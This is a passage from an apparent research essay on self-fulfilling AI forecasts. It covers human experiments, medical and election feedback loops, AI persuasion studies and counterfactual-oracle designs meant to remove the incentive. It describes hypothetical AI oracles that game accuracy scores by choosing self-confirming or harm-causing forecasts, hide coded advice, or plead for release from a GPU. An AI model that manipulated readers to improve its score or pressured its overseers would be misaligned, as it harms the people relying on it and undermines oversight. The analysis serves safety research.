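When each forecast has its own audience, a forecast of 0.7 scores better than one of 0.6 because it makes the result of its own show more predictable. When both forecasts are graded on the same show, they benefit equally from a more predictable result, so the more accurate one scores better. A method like GRPO would therefore probably lead a published forecaster toward self-confirming answers, but not toward exaggeration. This protection against exaggeration disappears if each answer goes to a different person and the developers grade it on what that person does.

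Chatbots are much closer to that situation. Developers commonly train them on people's ratings of their answers, and Bengio and colleagues point out that this rewards answers for their effects on the raters. Krueger and colleagues had noted that a system could do well under such training by making people want something easier to provide. The ratings measure whether people like an answer, not whether a forecast came true. But if a company also rewarded a chatbot when its predictions about individual users came true, each answer would have its own audience, as in the first column of the table.

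Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue for training forecasters on a much larger scale and list self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges this would raise. No one appears to have published an experiment that trained a language model on real outcomes its own forecasts had changed. The closest tests use small networks, like those of Hudson and Krueger's group, or simulations, like Armstrong's. In 2019, Byrnes asked for someone to test whether language models choose words for their effect on what follows, and that question also seems to be open.

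*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants made the same choice five times and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The predictions became more accurate over the rounds because participants changed their choices, even though the AI was not updated. If its developers had then trained it on those rounds, it would have learned from data that its own predictions had influenced.

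## Do people act so that predictions come true?

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* provides some of the most direct evidence that people can make an AI's predictions come true. The AI in its experiment didn't exist, and the researchers had fixed its predictions in advance, yet the predictions became more accurate. But the experiment was a game for small sums, and only one of the two predictions the researchers tried had this effect.

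### Two boxes and a prediction

The four studies, with 1,305 participants in all, used a version of Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle about how to choose when somebody has already predicted the choice. A participant can take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A holds $1. Before she chooses, an AI has supposedly predicted what she will do. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. She doesn't know the prediction, and her choice can't change what is in the box.

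Taking both boxes therefore always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. But someone who thinks the AI predicts well may give up the certain dollar and take only Box B, reasoning that people who do so usually find $3 in it, while people who take both usually end up with $1.

In Study 1, the researchers told half of 200 participants that an AI had decided what went into Box B, and told the other half that a random wheel had. In the AI group, 41 of 100 people took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 in the wheel group. The gap was larger in Study 2, which had 601 participants. About 15% took only Box B when a random generator filled it, compared with 42–45% when an AI supposedly filled it. Chatting first with a chatbot that asked about their purchases and their attitude to luck made little difference to what participants chose.

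Nobody had told the participants how accurate the AI was. Those in Study 2 guessed that it would be right about 62% of the time, which is too low to justify leaving the dollar, even for someone who treats her own choice as a clue to the prediction. She would expect 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 from Box B alone and $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14 from both boxes. Leaving the dollar would be the better choice for her only if the AI were right more than two-thirds of the time. People who left the dollar also rated the AI's accuracy about the same as people who took it.

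The researchers think the two groups differed in whether they treated their choice as a sign of what the AI had already predicted. Some participants said instead that they expected the AI to see them as cautious, so they did the opposite. Their choices count toward the same total, even though they were trying to prove a prediction wrong.

Study 3 put 303 people in three imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer a candidate a job, and it makes offers only to people it predicts won't interview elsewhere. The candidate must decide whether to accept an interview with another firm. Across the three situations, people gave up the extra opportunity in 26.7% of answers when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. So the effect isn't limited to AI. It may also be smaller than these differences, because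 the job story without a prediction didn't hint that the company prefers candidates who don't look elsewhere.

### The prediction that became more accurate

In the first three studies, people reacted to a prediction without knowing what it was, whereas an oracle's readers know its answer. Study 4, the five-round experiment, is closer to the oracle case because its 201 participants saw each prediction after choosing. For 100 of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the other 101, it always predicted that they would take both boxes.

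The predictions matched 50.7% of choices in the first round and 59.2% in the last. The improvement came from the group that the AI predicted would choose both boxes.

| Prediction in every round | Pay for taking only Box B | Pay for taking both | Predictions correct in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | $0 | $1 | About 69% |
| Only Box B | $3 | $4 | About 49% |

People may simply have learned from their payments. When the AI always predicted both boxes, Box B was always empty, and anyone who took it alone earned nothing. After a round or two, a person might switch to both boxes without trusting the AI at all. A random device that always left Box B empty might have taught people the same thing. The researchers didn't include one because a random device can't express a consistent expectation about someone unless the experimenters deceive participants.

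But payment doesn't fully explain this behavior. In the other group, people could have earned an extra dollar in every round by taking both boxes, yet about half kept doing what the AI predicted. In the group where Box B was always empty, about 31% still took only that box in the last round, twice the share that did so with a random generator in Study 2.

Participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed near 58%, but it rose by about one percentage point a round in the group where the AI predicted both boxes and fell by slightly more in the group where it predicted only Box B. Someone who saw only the first group's results might have concluded that the AI was learning.

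### A forecast that withholds treatment

The game cost people a few dollars at most, but in a hospital a forecast can decide who gets treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre trains a model on its old records to forecast survival, then treats only the patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours get worse forecasts because they die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the people who would have benefited.

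An invented example shows why the centre might not notice. The centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy does nothing for the first group but raises six-month survival in the second from 20% to 40%. The centre used to treat everyone but now treats only patients whose forecast is above 50%.

| Tumour | Model's forecast | Survival when everyone got treatment | Survival under the new rule |
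|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the usual measure of such models, the AUC, improves from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The average Brier penalty also improves, from 0.24 to 0.22. The forecast for fast-growing tumours is now 20 points too high, but deaths in that group have become so common that they are easier to predict.

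A reviewer who compared forecasts with survival in each group would notice the error. Retraining the model on the new records, the obvious repair, makes things worse. The new model forecasts 20%, the centre continues to withhold treatment, and 20% survive, so the forecast is now exactly right.

If the centre set its cutoff at 30% instead, the second group would have two self-confirming forecasts. A forecast of 40% would lead to treatment and 40% survival, and a forecast of 20% would lead to no treatment and 20% survival. The 20% forecast has the lower expected Brier penalty, 0.16 against 0.24, so an oracle trained only for its score would have a reason to choose it.

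Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. Their proof covers a simple case with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. In their simulations, the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even though the treatment effects weren't unusually strong. They also prove that if a model's forecasts match survival rates both before and after doctors start using it, it can't have helped anyone, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where treatment made no difference.

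They used no patient records, so their work shows how harm could stay hidden, not how often it happens. The same is true of an example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* by Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025). In the example, a hospital offers a scarce machine that oxygenates the blood only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for one kind of transplant patient, so these patients don't get the machine, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts 0% for them. Even if the machine improves enough to save some of these patients, the records won't show it.

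Doctors have long faced this problem without AI. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. The patients die, so nobody finds out whether the prediction was wrong. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates cases where the prediction changed the outcome from cases where the patient would have died anyway and the prediction changed only how they died. The two look the same in the records, so doctors can't easily learn from either.

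### Voters and traders

Election forecasts are easier to study because researchers can show different people different numbers. The way a forecast is written can change how many votes readers expect a candidate to get. The same polls can imply that a candidate will get 55% of the vote and that she has an 87% chance of winning. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed one or both kinds of number to 4,151 people. Those who saw only the 55% figure expected her to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those who saw only the 87% figure expected 64.6%.

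The researchers then had 1,171 people play a voting game for five rounds. A player could pay $1 to vote for her team, and she gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it didn't. They chose the forecasts at random. Forecasting a team's chance of winning as 20 points away from even, rather than even, reduced voting by 3.4%, and forecasting it as 40 points away reduced voting by 6.9%. The predicted share of the vote had no detectable effect.

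This doesn't show that a forecast can change who wins. The researchers found no sign that players on the favoured team reacted differently from players on the other team, and if both sides stay at home at the same rate, the winner is the same. The result changes only if the forecast discourages one side more. Suppose 50.5% of likely voters support a candidate, and a confident forecast that she will win keeps 3.4% of her supporters at home but none of her opponent's. She then gets 48.8 votes for every 49.5 that her opponent gets, so the forecast makes her lose.

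Westwood and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened to Hillary Clinton in 2016. Forecasters gave her a 70–99% chance of winning, and forecasting sites had mostly left-leaning audiences. She lost Michigan by 0.2% of the vote, so a small effect could have been enough to change the result there. But nobody measured how many of her supporters stayed at home because of a forecast, so this is still a conjecture.

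Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a natural experiment in French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls from elsewhere. In *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023) used daily records of postal votes in Geneva and found that turnout in Swiss referendums rose sharply just after a poll showed a close race. But for *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) sent Americans polls showing either a close or a lopsided race, and the polls changed people's beliefs about the race but not whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) report the opposite in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*.

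Studies also differ on which side benefits. Bursztyn and colleagues found in the 2024 version of their study that close polls raised the underdog's share of the vote, by enough to reverse some important results under plausible assumptions. In the laboratory elections in Klor and Winter's *On Public Opinion Polls and Voter Turnout*, telling closely divided groups how they were split raised turnout more on the slightly larger side. The first effect makes a forecast that the leader will win less likely to come true, while the second makes it more likely. An oracle would need information about the electorate to predict which effect would occur.

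Markets can react within minutes. On the night of the 2018 US elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and its live model briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds of this on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The mistaken forecast may not have caused all of this movement, because traders could see the same partial counts and might have misread them too.

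The Republicans lost the House anyway. The forecast may have moved prices, but it didn't make itself true.

Two other common claims about markets are plausible but have even less evidence. One is that shares rise when the investor Warren Buffett buys them because others copy him, but he may simply pick shares that were going to rise. The other is that option prices moved closer to a well-known pricing formula because traders started using it, but traders may have adopted the formula because it already worked fairly well.

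### Forecasts that defeat themselves

In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will be destroyed. They repent, and the city survives. Many useful warnings also help prevent what they predict, which can make a good forecaster seem inaccurate.

Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. The doctors give fluids and drugs, and the blood pressure doesn't fall. The model seems to overestimate the risk more as the treatment works better, so a hospital that judges it by accuracy might switch it off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues likewise found cases where a model's AUC (a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk) falls because its forecasts have helped patients.

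Scoring forecasts for accuracy might lead doctors to stop giving a treatment that works. Suppose that 80% of a certain group will develop low blood pressure without treatment and 30% with it, and that doctors treat anyone whose forecast risk is above 60%. A forecast of 80% leads to treatment, which lowers the risk to 30%, so the forecast is much too high. If the developers retrain the model on the results, it forecasts 30%, the doctors stop treating these patients, and the risk returns to 80%. The new forecast is therefore wrong too, and no other forecast would come true either.

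| Forecast risk | What doctors do | Risk that follows | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Treat | 30% | 0.46 |
| 61% | Treat | 30% | 0.31 |
| 60% | Don't treat | 80% | 0.20 |
| 30% | Don't treat | 80% | 0.41 |

The best score goes to a forecast of 60%, the highest number that doesn't trigger treatment. An oracle trained only for this score would be rewarded for keeping its warning just below the doctors' cutoff, even though 50 more patients in every 100 would then develop low blood pressure. So questions where an honest warning leads people to prevent the predicted outcome aren't necessarily safe. The oracle can't make its forecast exactly true, but it can still improve its score by preventing a helpful reaction.

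Epidemic forecasts are a natural place to look for self-defeating warnings. During the 2014–15 Ebola outbreak in Sierra Leone, a research group published weekly forecasts of new cases. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* later found that the group's forecasts for the country's Western Area tended to be too high. The bias of the best version of the group's model grew from 12% one week ahead to 44% five weeks ahead, on a scale where zero means no bias and 100% means that every forecast was entirely above the true figure.

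The forecasts may have been too high because they alarmed people, which brought more help and made people more careful. The researchers think transmission fell because of extra isolation beds and changes in behaviour, but they didn't measure whether the forecasts caused either. They also assumed in their model that transmission would stay constant in the coming weeks, so its forecasts would be too high whenever transmission fell. The model had also overestimated cases in a simulated epidemic, where nobody could have reacted to the forecasts. The errors therefore more likely came from the model itself, though the forecasts may still have had some effect.

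A market oracle's prediction can seem to come true at first, then prove false because people acted on it. Suppose a famous investor warns people away from private equity funds, which invest in companies not listed on a stock exchange. The funds have four possible projects of equal size, which will return 12%, 8%, 4% and 0%. The investor predicts an average return of 6%, which is what the funds would earn by financing all four. People respond by withdrawing half the money. If the fund managers can tell good projects from bad ones, they finance only the best two, and the average return rises to 10%.

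The investor predicted the baseline correctly but not what happened. Yet shares in the companies that run these funds may have fallen as soon as people heard the warning, so a forecast of that fall could have come true. Whether the prediction confirms or defeats itself therefore depends on what it is about and when someone checks it.

Whether the prediction fails also depends on how the money moves. If investors only trade existing shares with each other, the price changes but the projects don't, so the 6% return stands. It also stands if the managers pick projects no better than chance. If the prediction fails, investors may stop trusting someone whose judgment was sound. This argument is theoretical and would be hard to test, because fund returns also depend on interest rates, the managers' skill and risks that are hard to estimate in young companies.

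### Nobody chose these forecasts for their effect

In all these cases, the forecast influenced people by accident or because an experimenter set it. The box study's researchers fixed their predictions before anyone reacted, the hospital models learn from old records, and the 2018 election forecast was a mistake. People have sometimes misled others deliberately. In the first half of the twentieth century, American newspapers printed accusations that partisans were manipulating betting odds to draw voters to their side. More recently, some PredictIt traders invented polls to fool other traders.

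None of these studies documents an AI that chose a forecast because announcing it would make it come true, and no confirmed case seems to be public. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful attempt would produce an accurate forecast, and people seldom investigate accurate forecasts.

The box study does show what an AI might learn if it could choose its predictions. By the fifth round, predicting "both boxes" was right about 69% of the time, and predicting "only Box B" about 49%. A system that tried both and kept the more accurate one would always predict "both boxes". Participants would then earn about $0.69 a round, compared with about $3.51 under the other prediction. Most of that loss comes from the rules of the game, which let the prediction empty the box directly, whereas an oracle could cause harm only through what people decide after reading its answer.

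## How does this differ from ordinary persuasion?

Like an advertisement or a campaign speech, an oracle's answer changes the world only if it reaches somebody who acts on it. So the self-fulfilling oracle may just be a persuasive AI. If so, existing research would be useful here, because researchers have measured AI persuasion directly and have begun to test defences against it.

People who worry about AI persuasion usually imagine a persuader with an aim, such as a campaign seeking votes, a swindler seeking money, or an AI trying to get its overseers to overlook something it has done. In the most dramatic version, which Tadepalli (2026) describes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, an AI that can't yet act in the world convinces people to act on its behalf. In each case, the persuader starts with something it is trying to get people to believe or do, then looks for words that will achieve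 it.

### How well AI models persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift toward the persuader's side, compared with people who chatted about a non-political topic.

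| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | About 9.7 |
| AI | About 13–14 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare. For coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them.

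The AI's advantage came from how much it could say. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, which fell to about 12 when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. The number of claims predicted how much participants shifted better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong.

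In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p.

Manipulative tactics don't seem to explain much of this power. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person had to form a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them of one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

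In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one such tactic when the researchers had asked for them, and 8.8% when they hadn't. Both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards, but neither did significantly better than the other. The tactics did help in a few other comparisons. For example, only the version told to manipulate beat the cards at reversing people's preferences between supplements.

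Conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt tended to change fewer minds. This is only a correlation, and the model may have used such appeals when people were already resisting. Still, it is a small reason to doubt that the plea from the system trapped in a GPU would work, since it relies on both fear and guilt.

AI can also persuade people of things that are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk to AI models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, depending on their instructions. When the researchers told a model to use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting the theory.

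### Four definitions of manipulation

None of these experiments involved a self-fulfilling forecast. Comparing definitions of manipulation on four cases helps show whether such a forecast belongs in the same category. Three are stories about AI: the forecast of zero profit that leads an owner to close his company, the profit figure that spells SUPERINT, and the GPU plea. In the fourth, a doctor honestly tells a patient that she probably won't recover. The patient loses heart, stops doing her exercises, and doesn't recover.

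Some definitions distinguish manipulation from persuasion by how it affects a person's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion offers facts and arguments that the person can examine. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) makes much the same distinction.

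A second family of definitions requires secrecy. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how somebody makes decisions (discussed in Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*). Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, call hidden influence the most influential view in the field, but object that it misses guilt trips, which can work even when the victim sees exactly what is happening.

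Other definitions depend on the manipulator's intentions. For Carroll and colleagues, a system has *intent* if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, which doesn't require it to be conscious. Baron, another philosopher they cite, requires only that the manipulator intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that lawyers could consider the intentions of an AI's designers or users, or ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as they do in negligence cases.

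An incentive to influence people is a weaker condition than intent. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has such an incentive if influencing people would improve its reward in training, even if it never does so. One way to look for an incentive is to draw a causal diagram and check whether any path runs from the system's output, through somebody's behaviour, to its score. An oracle graded on published forecasts has such a path, because its answer affects the reader, the reader affects the outcome, and the outcome determines the score.

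| Case | Gets round reason? | Hidden? | Intended? | Incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of zero | Arguably not | Yes, if the owner doesn't know why the AI chose zero | Only if the AI compared answers by their effects | Yes, if developers grade published forecasts |
| SUPERINT | Partly, since the advice comes without reasons | The advice is in code, but he decodes it; the AI's purpose stays hidden | Almost certainly | Yes, as above |
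| GPU plea | Yes | The pressure is open; the reason for it isn't | Perhaps; it could come from a reasoning error | Yes for total accuracy, no if training corrects each word separately |
| Honest prognosis | Not deliberately | No | No | Not usually |

The definitions disagree most about the zero forecast. The owner has good evidence that the AI is accurate, and a forecast of zero usually means trouble. His only mistake is to assume that profits would be zero whatever he did. If somebody told him that the forecast would come true only because he was about to give up, and that the company would otherwise make $100,000, he would surely carry on. The forecast affects him only because he doesn't know why the AI chose it, so it counts as hidden influence even if he reasoned well from what he knew.

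In the plea, by contrast, the watcher can see that the system is pressuring him, and the pressure works through fear and pity. A definition of manipulation that required complete secrecy would therefore exclude the most obviously manipulative text of the four.

The doctor isn't manipulating anyone, yet some definitions come close to saying that she is. King and Mertens (2023) note in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that some self-fulfilling prognoses may work as nocebo effects, in which patients get worse because they expect to. Such an effect bypasses a patient's reason as completely as any trick could. Akbulut and colleagues' definition excludes the doctor only because it includes the word "deliberately", which makes manipulation depend on intent. Applying that definition to an AI would again require asking whether it chose the answer for its effect.

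An incentive to manipulate is not enough to make the doctor manipulative. If the hospital started paying her a bonus for accurate prognoses, she would have a reason to discourage patients, but she wouldn't be manipulating them if she said only what she would have said anyway. Carroll and colleagues agree that a system can have an incentive to manipulate without acting on it, and that it could manipulate someone by chance without having one. But they expect training incentives to cause much of the manipulation that AI systems learn, so an incentive is a useful warning sign.

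Adding harm to the definition doesn't help much. Carroll and colleagues discuss one proposal that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. By that test, the zero forecast harms the owner, but the honest prognosis may harm the patient too.

Byrnes calls a prediction manipulative if the system chose it partly for its effects on what happens next. This would be too broad for people, since a doctor who breaks bad news gently also chooses her words for their effect. It works better for an oracle that is supposed to say only what will happen, because the effects of its answer should play no part in the choice. A commenter pointed out that such an oracle would still need to consider its readers sometimes. If it told somebody "You aren't going to think about ice cream", hearing the prediction would make it false. But an oracle can avoid predictions like that without choosing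 among the true ones by how they influence people.

### What a fact-checker would miss

Self-fulfilling answers arguably differ from ordinary persuasion because they turn out to be correct when somebody checks them. Costello and colleagues' instruction to be accurate worked because promoting a conspiracy theory is much harder without false claims. The same instruction wouldn't stop the zero forecast, and developers who reward accurate forecasts would reward it.

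A persuader's motive can also reveal the persuasion. Someone who learns that a chatbot's owner sells solar panels can discount the chatbot's praise for them. An oracle trained for accuracy has no such motive, because it does equally well with any outcome it can predict, so its influence is hard to find even for an auditor who suspects it.

For example, suppose that 1,000 founders are in the same position as the one whose startup has a 0.4 chance of success if she hears no forecast. The oracle tells 375 of them that their chance is 0.9 and the other 625 that it is 0.1, and each forecast makes itself true. The average chance of success is then

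(375 × 0.9 + 625 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.4,

which is exactly what it would have been without the oracle. An auditor who looked for a slant would find none, and the forecasts would match the results in both groups. Yet the oracle would have changed every founder's prospects. An ordinary persuader would be easier to catch, because it would push most of them the same way.

The oracle also persuades by different means. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI lost its advantage when it had to write short, slow messages. A limit on length might therefore weaken an AI that argues, but the zero forecast is already a single digit. Readers believe it because the oracle's past forecasts were accurate, which is a good reason to believe the next one.

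A reader can understand that the oracle's answer is self-fulfilling and still act on it. A trader may know that a share will rise only because the oracle has said it will, and buy it for that reason. Explaining the effect to her wouldn't remove it.

### The same readers, with the same limits

An oracle doesn't need a new kind of influence to make its answers come true. King and Mertens list ordinary reasons why people rely on a prediction: the predictor has a good reputation, the prediction is welcome, other people are relying on it, or nothing better is available. Political candidates have long taken advantage of such reactions by announcing that they are going to win. If an oracle can influence people only in the ways that other texts do, evidence about the limits of persuasion should apply to it too.

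Some of that evidence is reassuring. In Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users to sit through a debate. Tadepalli also argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies hasn't carried over to the real world.

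The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation decision.

These limits are less reassuring for forecasts than for political arguments. An oracle's readers come to it with a question and want to act on the answer, so nobody has to force them into a conversation. The effect also doesn't have to last. The participants who gave money to Save the Children had still given it even if they felt no more generous months later, and an owner who closes his company in a bad week may not be able to reopen it.

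Limits on influence also matter because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a system that can barely affect people will usually have little incentive to try. The theatre's oracle, for instance, had almost nothing to gain by exaggerating to an audience that paid little attention. If forecasts turn out to move people as little as quiet argument moved Kalla's participants, training would have very little manipulation to reward.

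Some defences carry over too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers warned some people before an AI tried to change their minds, and in one study they also revealed the AI's motives. The warnings gave some protection. A warning could also help the company owner, but it would have to tell him that the forecast might depend on his own reaction. Telling him that AI can be manipulative would help less, because he might check the report for lies and find none. Labelling a message as AI-generated seems to do little, according to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

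Only some of the stories describe ordinary manipulation. The GPU plea does, though its motive is odd. It relies on a false claim and pressure, and a watcher who has learned to ignore threats is safe from it. The report that frightens the dying patient is mostly ordinary manipulation too, although it might pass an accuracy check. SUPERINT is in between, because the owner can weigh its advice and reject it, but the number still scores well if he follows the advice. The stock forecast and the forecasts of zero and ten million are the clearest examples of a separate problem. They influence people in familiar ways, but checking them against events makes the problem worse.

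The solar-cell answer, by contrast, involves hardly any persuasion, because the researchers were following their own routine. Research on how to resist persuasion is therefore of little use to them.

### Why a true prediction can still be at fault

King and Mertens argue that the problem with self-fulfilling predictions, apart from any bad results, is that they usually begin with a mistake about what the people involved can influence, and the prediction's truth then hides the mistake. This objection doesn't depend on manipulation.

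They illustrate this with two police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high. A software fault has made the forecasts random, but nobody knows. The first captain sends extra officers to the forecast areas. The second keeps patrols the same everywhere and only rotates which officers get the difficult ones.

Suppose every area records ten crimes a month under normal patrols and fifteen when patrols double, because more officers notice more crime. The first captain sees fifteen crimes in the forecast areas and ten elsewhere, so the forecasts look good. The second sees ten everywhere and concludes that the software is faulty. The forecasts were equally worthless, but only the second captain got what King and Mertens call an error signal.

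The first captain will now probably trust the software more. If its developers retrain it on her figures, it will also learn to send her back to the same areas. King and Mertens treat these as separate feedback loops, since the captain's trust can grow even if nobody updates the software. She may believe she is being careful because she compares the forecasts with the results every month, but the extra patrols have made that comparison unreliable.

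It is also hard to hold anyone responsible. If recorded crime rises in one neighbourhood, the developers can say they only predicted it, and the captain can say she only acted on the prediction. Both treat the rise as something that was going to happen anyway, so neither thinks they caused it.

This account explains why the doctor's prognosis is troubling even though she has manipulated nobody. If her discouraged patients keep failing to recover, she cannot tell which of them would otherwise have done well. An honest prediction can therefore have the fault that King and Mertens describe. The plea for zeros is manipulative but doesn't have this fault, because it never comes true.

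King and Mertens wrote mainly about predictions that fulfil themselves by accident. They allow that a predictor might do it on purpose by luring others into the mistake, as an oracle would if it forecast zero because the owner would then give up. But they argue that a fully informed group can't use a self-fulfilling prediction deliberately, since once everyone knows that the forecast will come true only because they act on it, it is no longer a prediction. That seems right for the owner but less clear for the traders. If they all know that the oracle's forecast moves the price, it works more like a signal to buy, and it still comes true.

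The point about missing error signals also needs a qualification, because an oracle that exaggerates to improve its score leaves an error that careful record-keepers could find.

### People who never see the forecast

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a more political argument in her book *Prophecy* (2026), which she discusses in the University of Oxford's podcast *Prophecy* (2026). She says that predictions in public life are usually "power plays in disguise". In her view, a technology executive who announces that everybody will soon use AI for everything is trying to sell something, even though he sounds as if he is describing the future. People who accept his prediction as fact, she argues, then make it true.

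This example is ordinary persuasion, since the executive wants a particular result. Her hiring example is closer to the oracle, because the prediction can come true without anyone wanting it to. An algorithm rates somebody as a poor candidate, and because many companies use much the same algorithm or data, they all turn him down. The companies can then say that the algorithm was right, since he never found a job.

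Nobody persuaded him of anything either. The employers read the forecast and he didn't, so resisting persuasion would not have helped him. The same is true of a patient who loses treatment because a model predicts a poor chance of survival. Definitions of manipulation focus on a message's effect on its reader, so they can miss harm to the person it is about.

Véliz therefore thinks that a prediction about an individual often works as a verdict, and that institutions shouldn't use such predictions to decide jobs, grants or criminal sentences. She accepts predictions about whole populations, for example in public health. As a precedent for limits, she mentions that ancient Rome banned predictions of a person's death because the person often ended up murdered.

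Parts of her argument go too far. She says the future is unknowable, but AI forecasters now come close to the accuracy of betting markets on some questions, and she herself says she checks a weather app. The Philosopher's review *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026) also questions her claim that statements about the future are never factual, since two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. Her case about hiring doesn't need either claim, because the algorithm would have the same power over the candidate even if it were an excellent forecaster.

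She advises people to treat predictions as invitations to defy them. When readers can affect the outcome, this might even reduce an oracle's incentive to misstate the odds. In the theatre example, that incentive was much weaker when the audience did the opposite of what it expected others to do. But a habit of defiance would lead people to ignore honest warnings, and the job candidate can't defy a forecast that only employers see. Her proposed limits on predictions about individuals would help him more, but they would do nothing about forecasts of bank runs or share prices, where readers themselves make the forecast come true.

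## Can an oracle be kept from choosing answers for their effect?

Véliz's limits would restrict what institutions may do with a forecast, whereas AI safety researchers have mostly tried to change the oracle. Some designs stop a published answer from affecting the oracle's score through what readers do, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. Others leave that effect in place but limit which answers the oracle can choose.

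### Grading only what nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the counterfactual oracle, which writes its answer before a random draw decides what happens to it. Most of the time, the developers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then does anyone read the answer. Occasionally there is an *erasure*: the answer stays hidden from everybody, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores it. The reward is

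R = I × S,

where I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if there wasn't, and S is the score from a proper scoring rule.

An answer can influence readers only when I = 0, and then the reward is zero however they react. When I = 1 there are no readers, so the outcome can't depend on the answer and the scoring rule works as intended. For a yes-or-no question with baseline b and a chance e of erasure, the expected Brier penalty for an answer p is

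e × [(p − b)² + b(1 − b)].

The oracle can't change b, so its best answer is p = b, and the founder would hear 0.4. Since e only multiplies the whole penalty, hiding one answer in a thousand gives the same best answer as hiding half, though the oracle would learn much more slowly.

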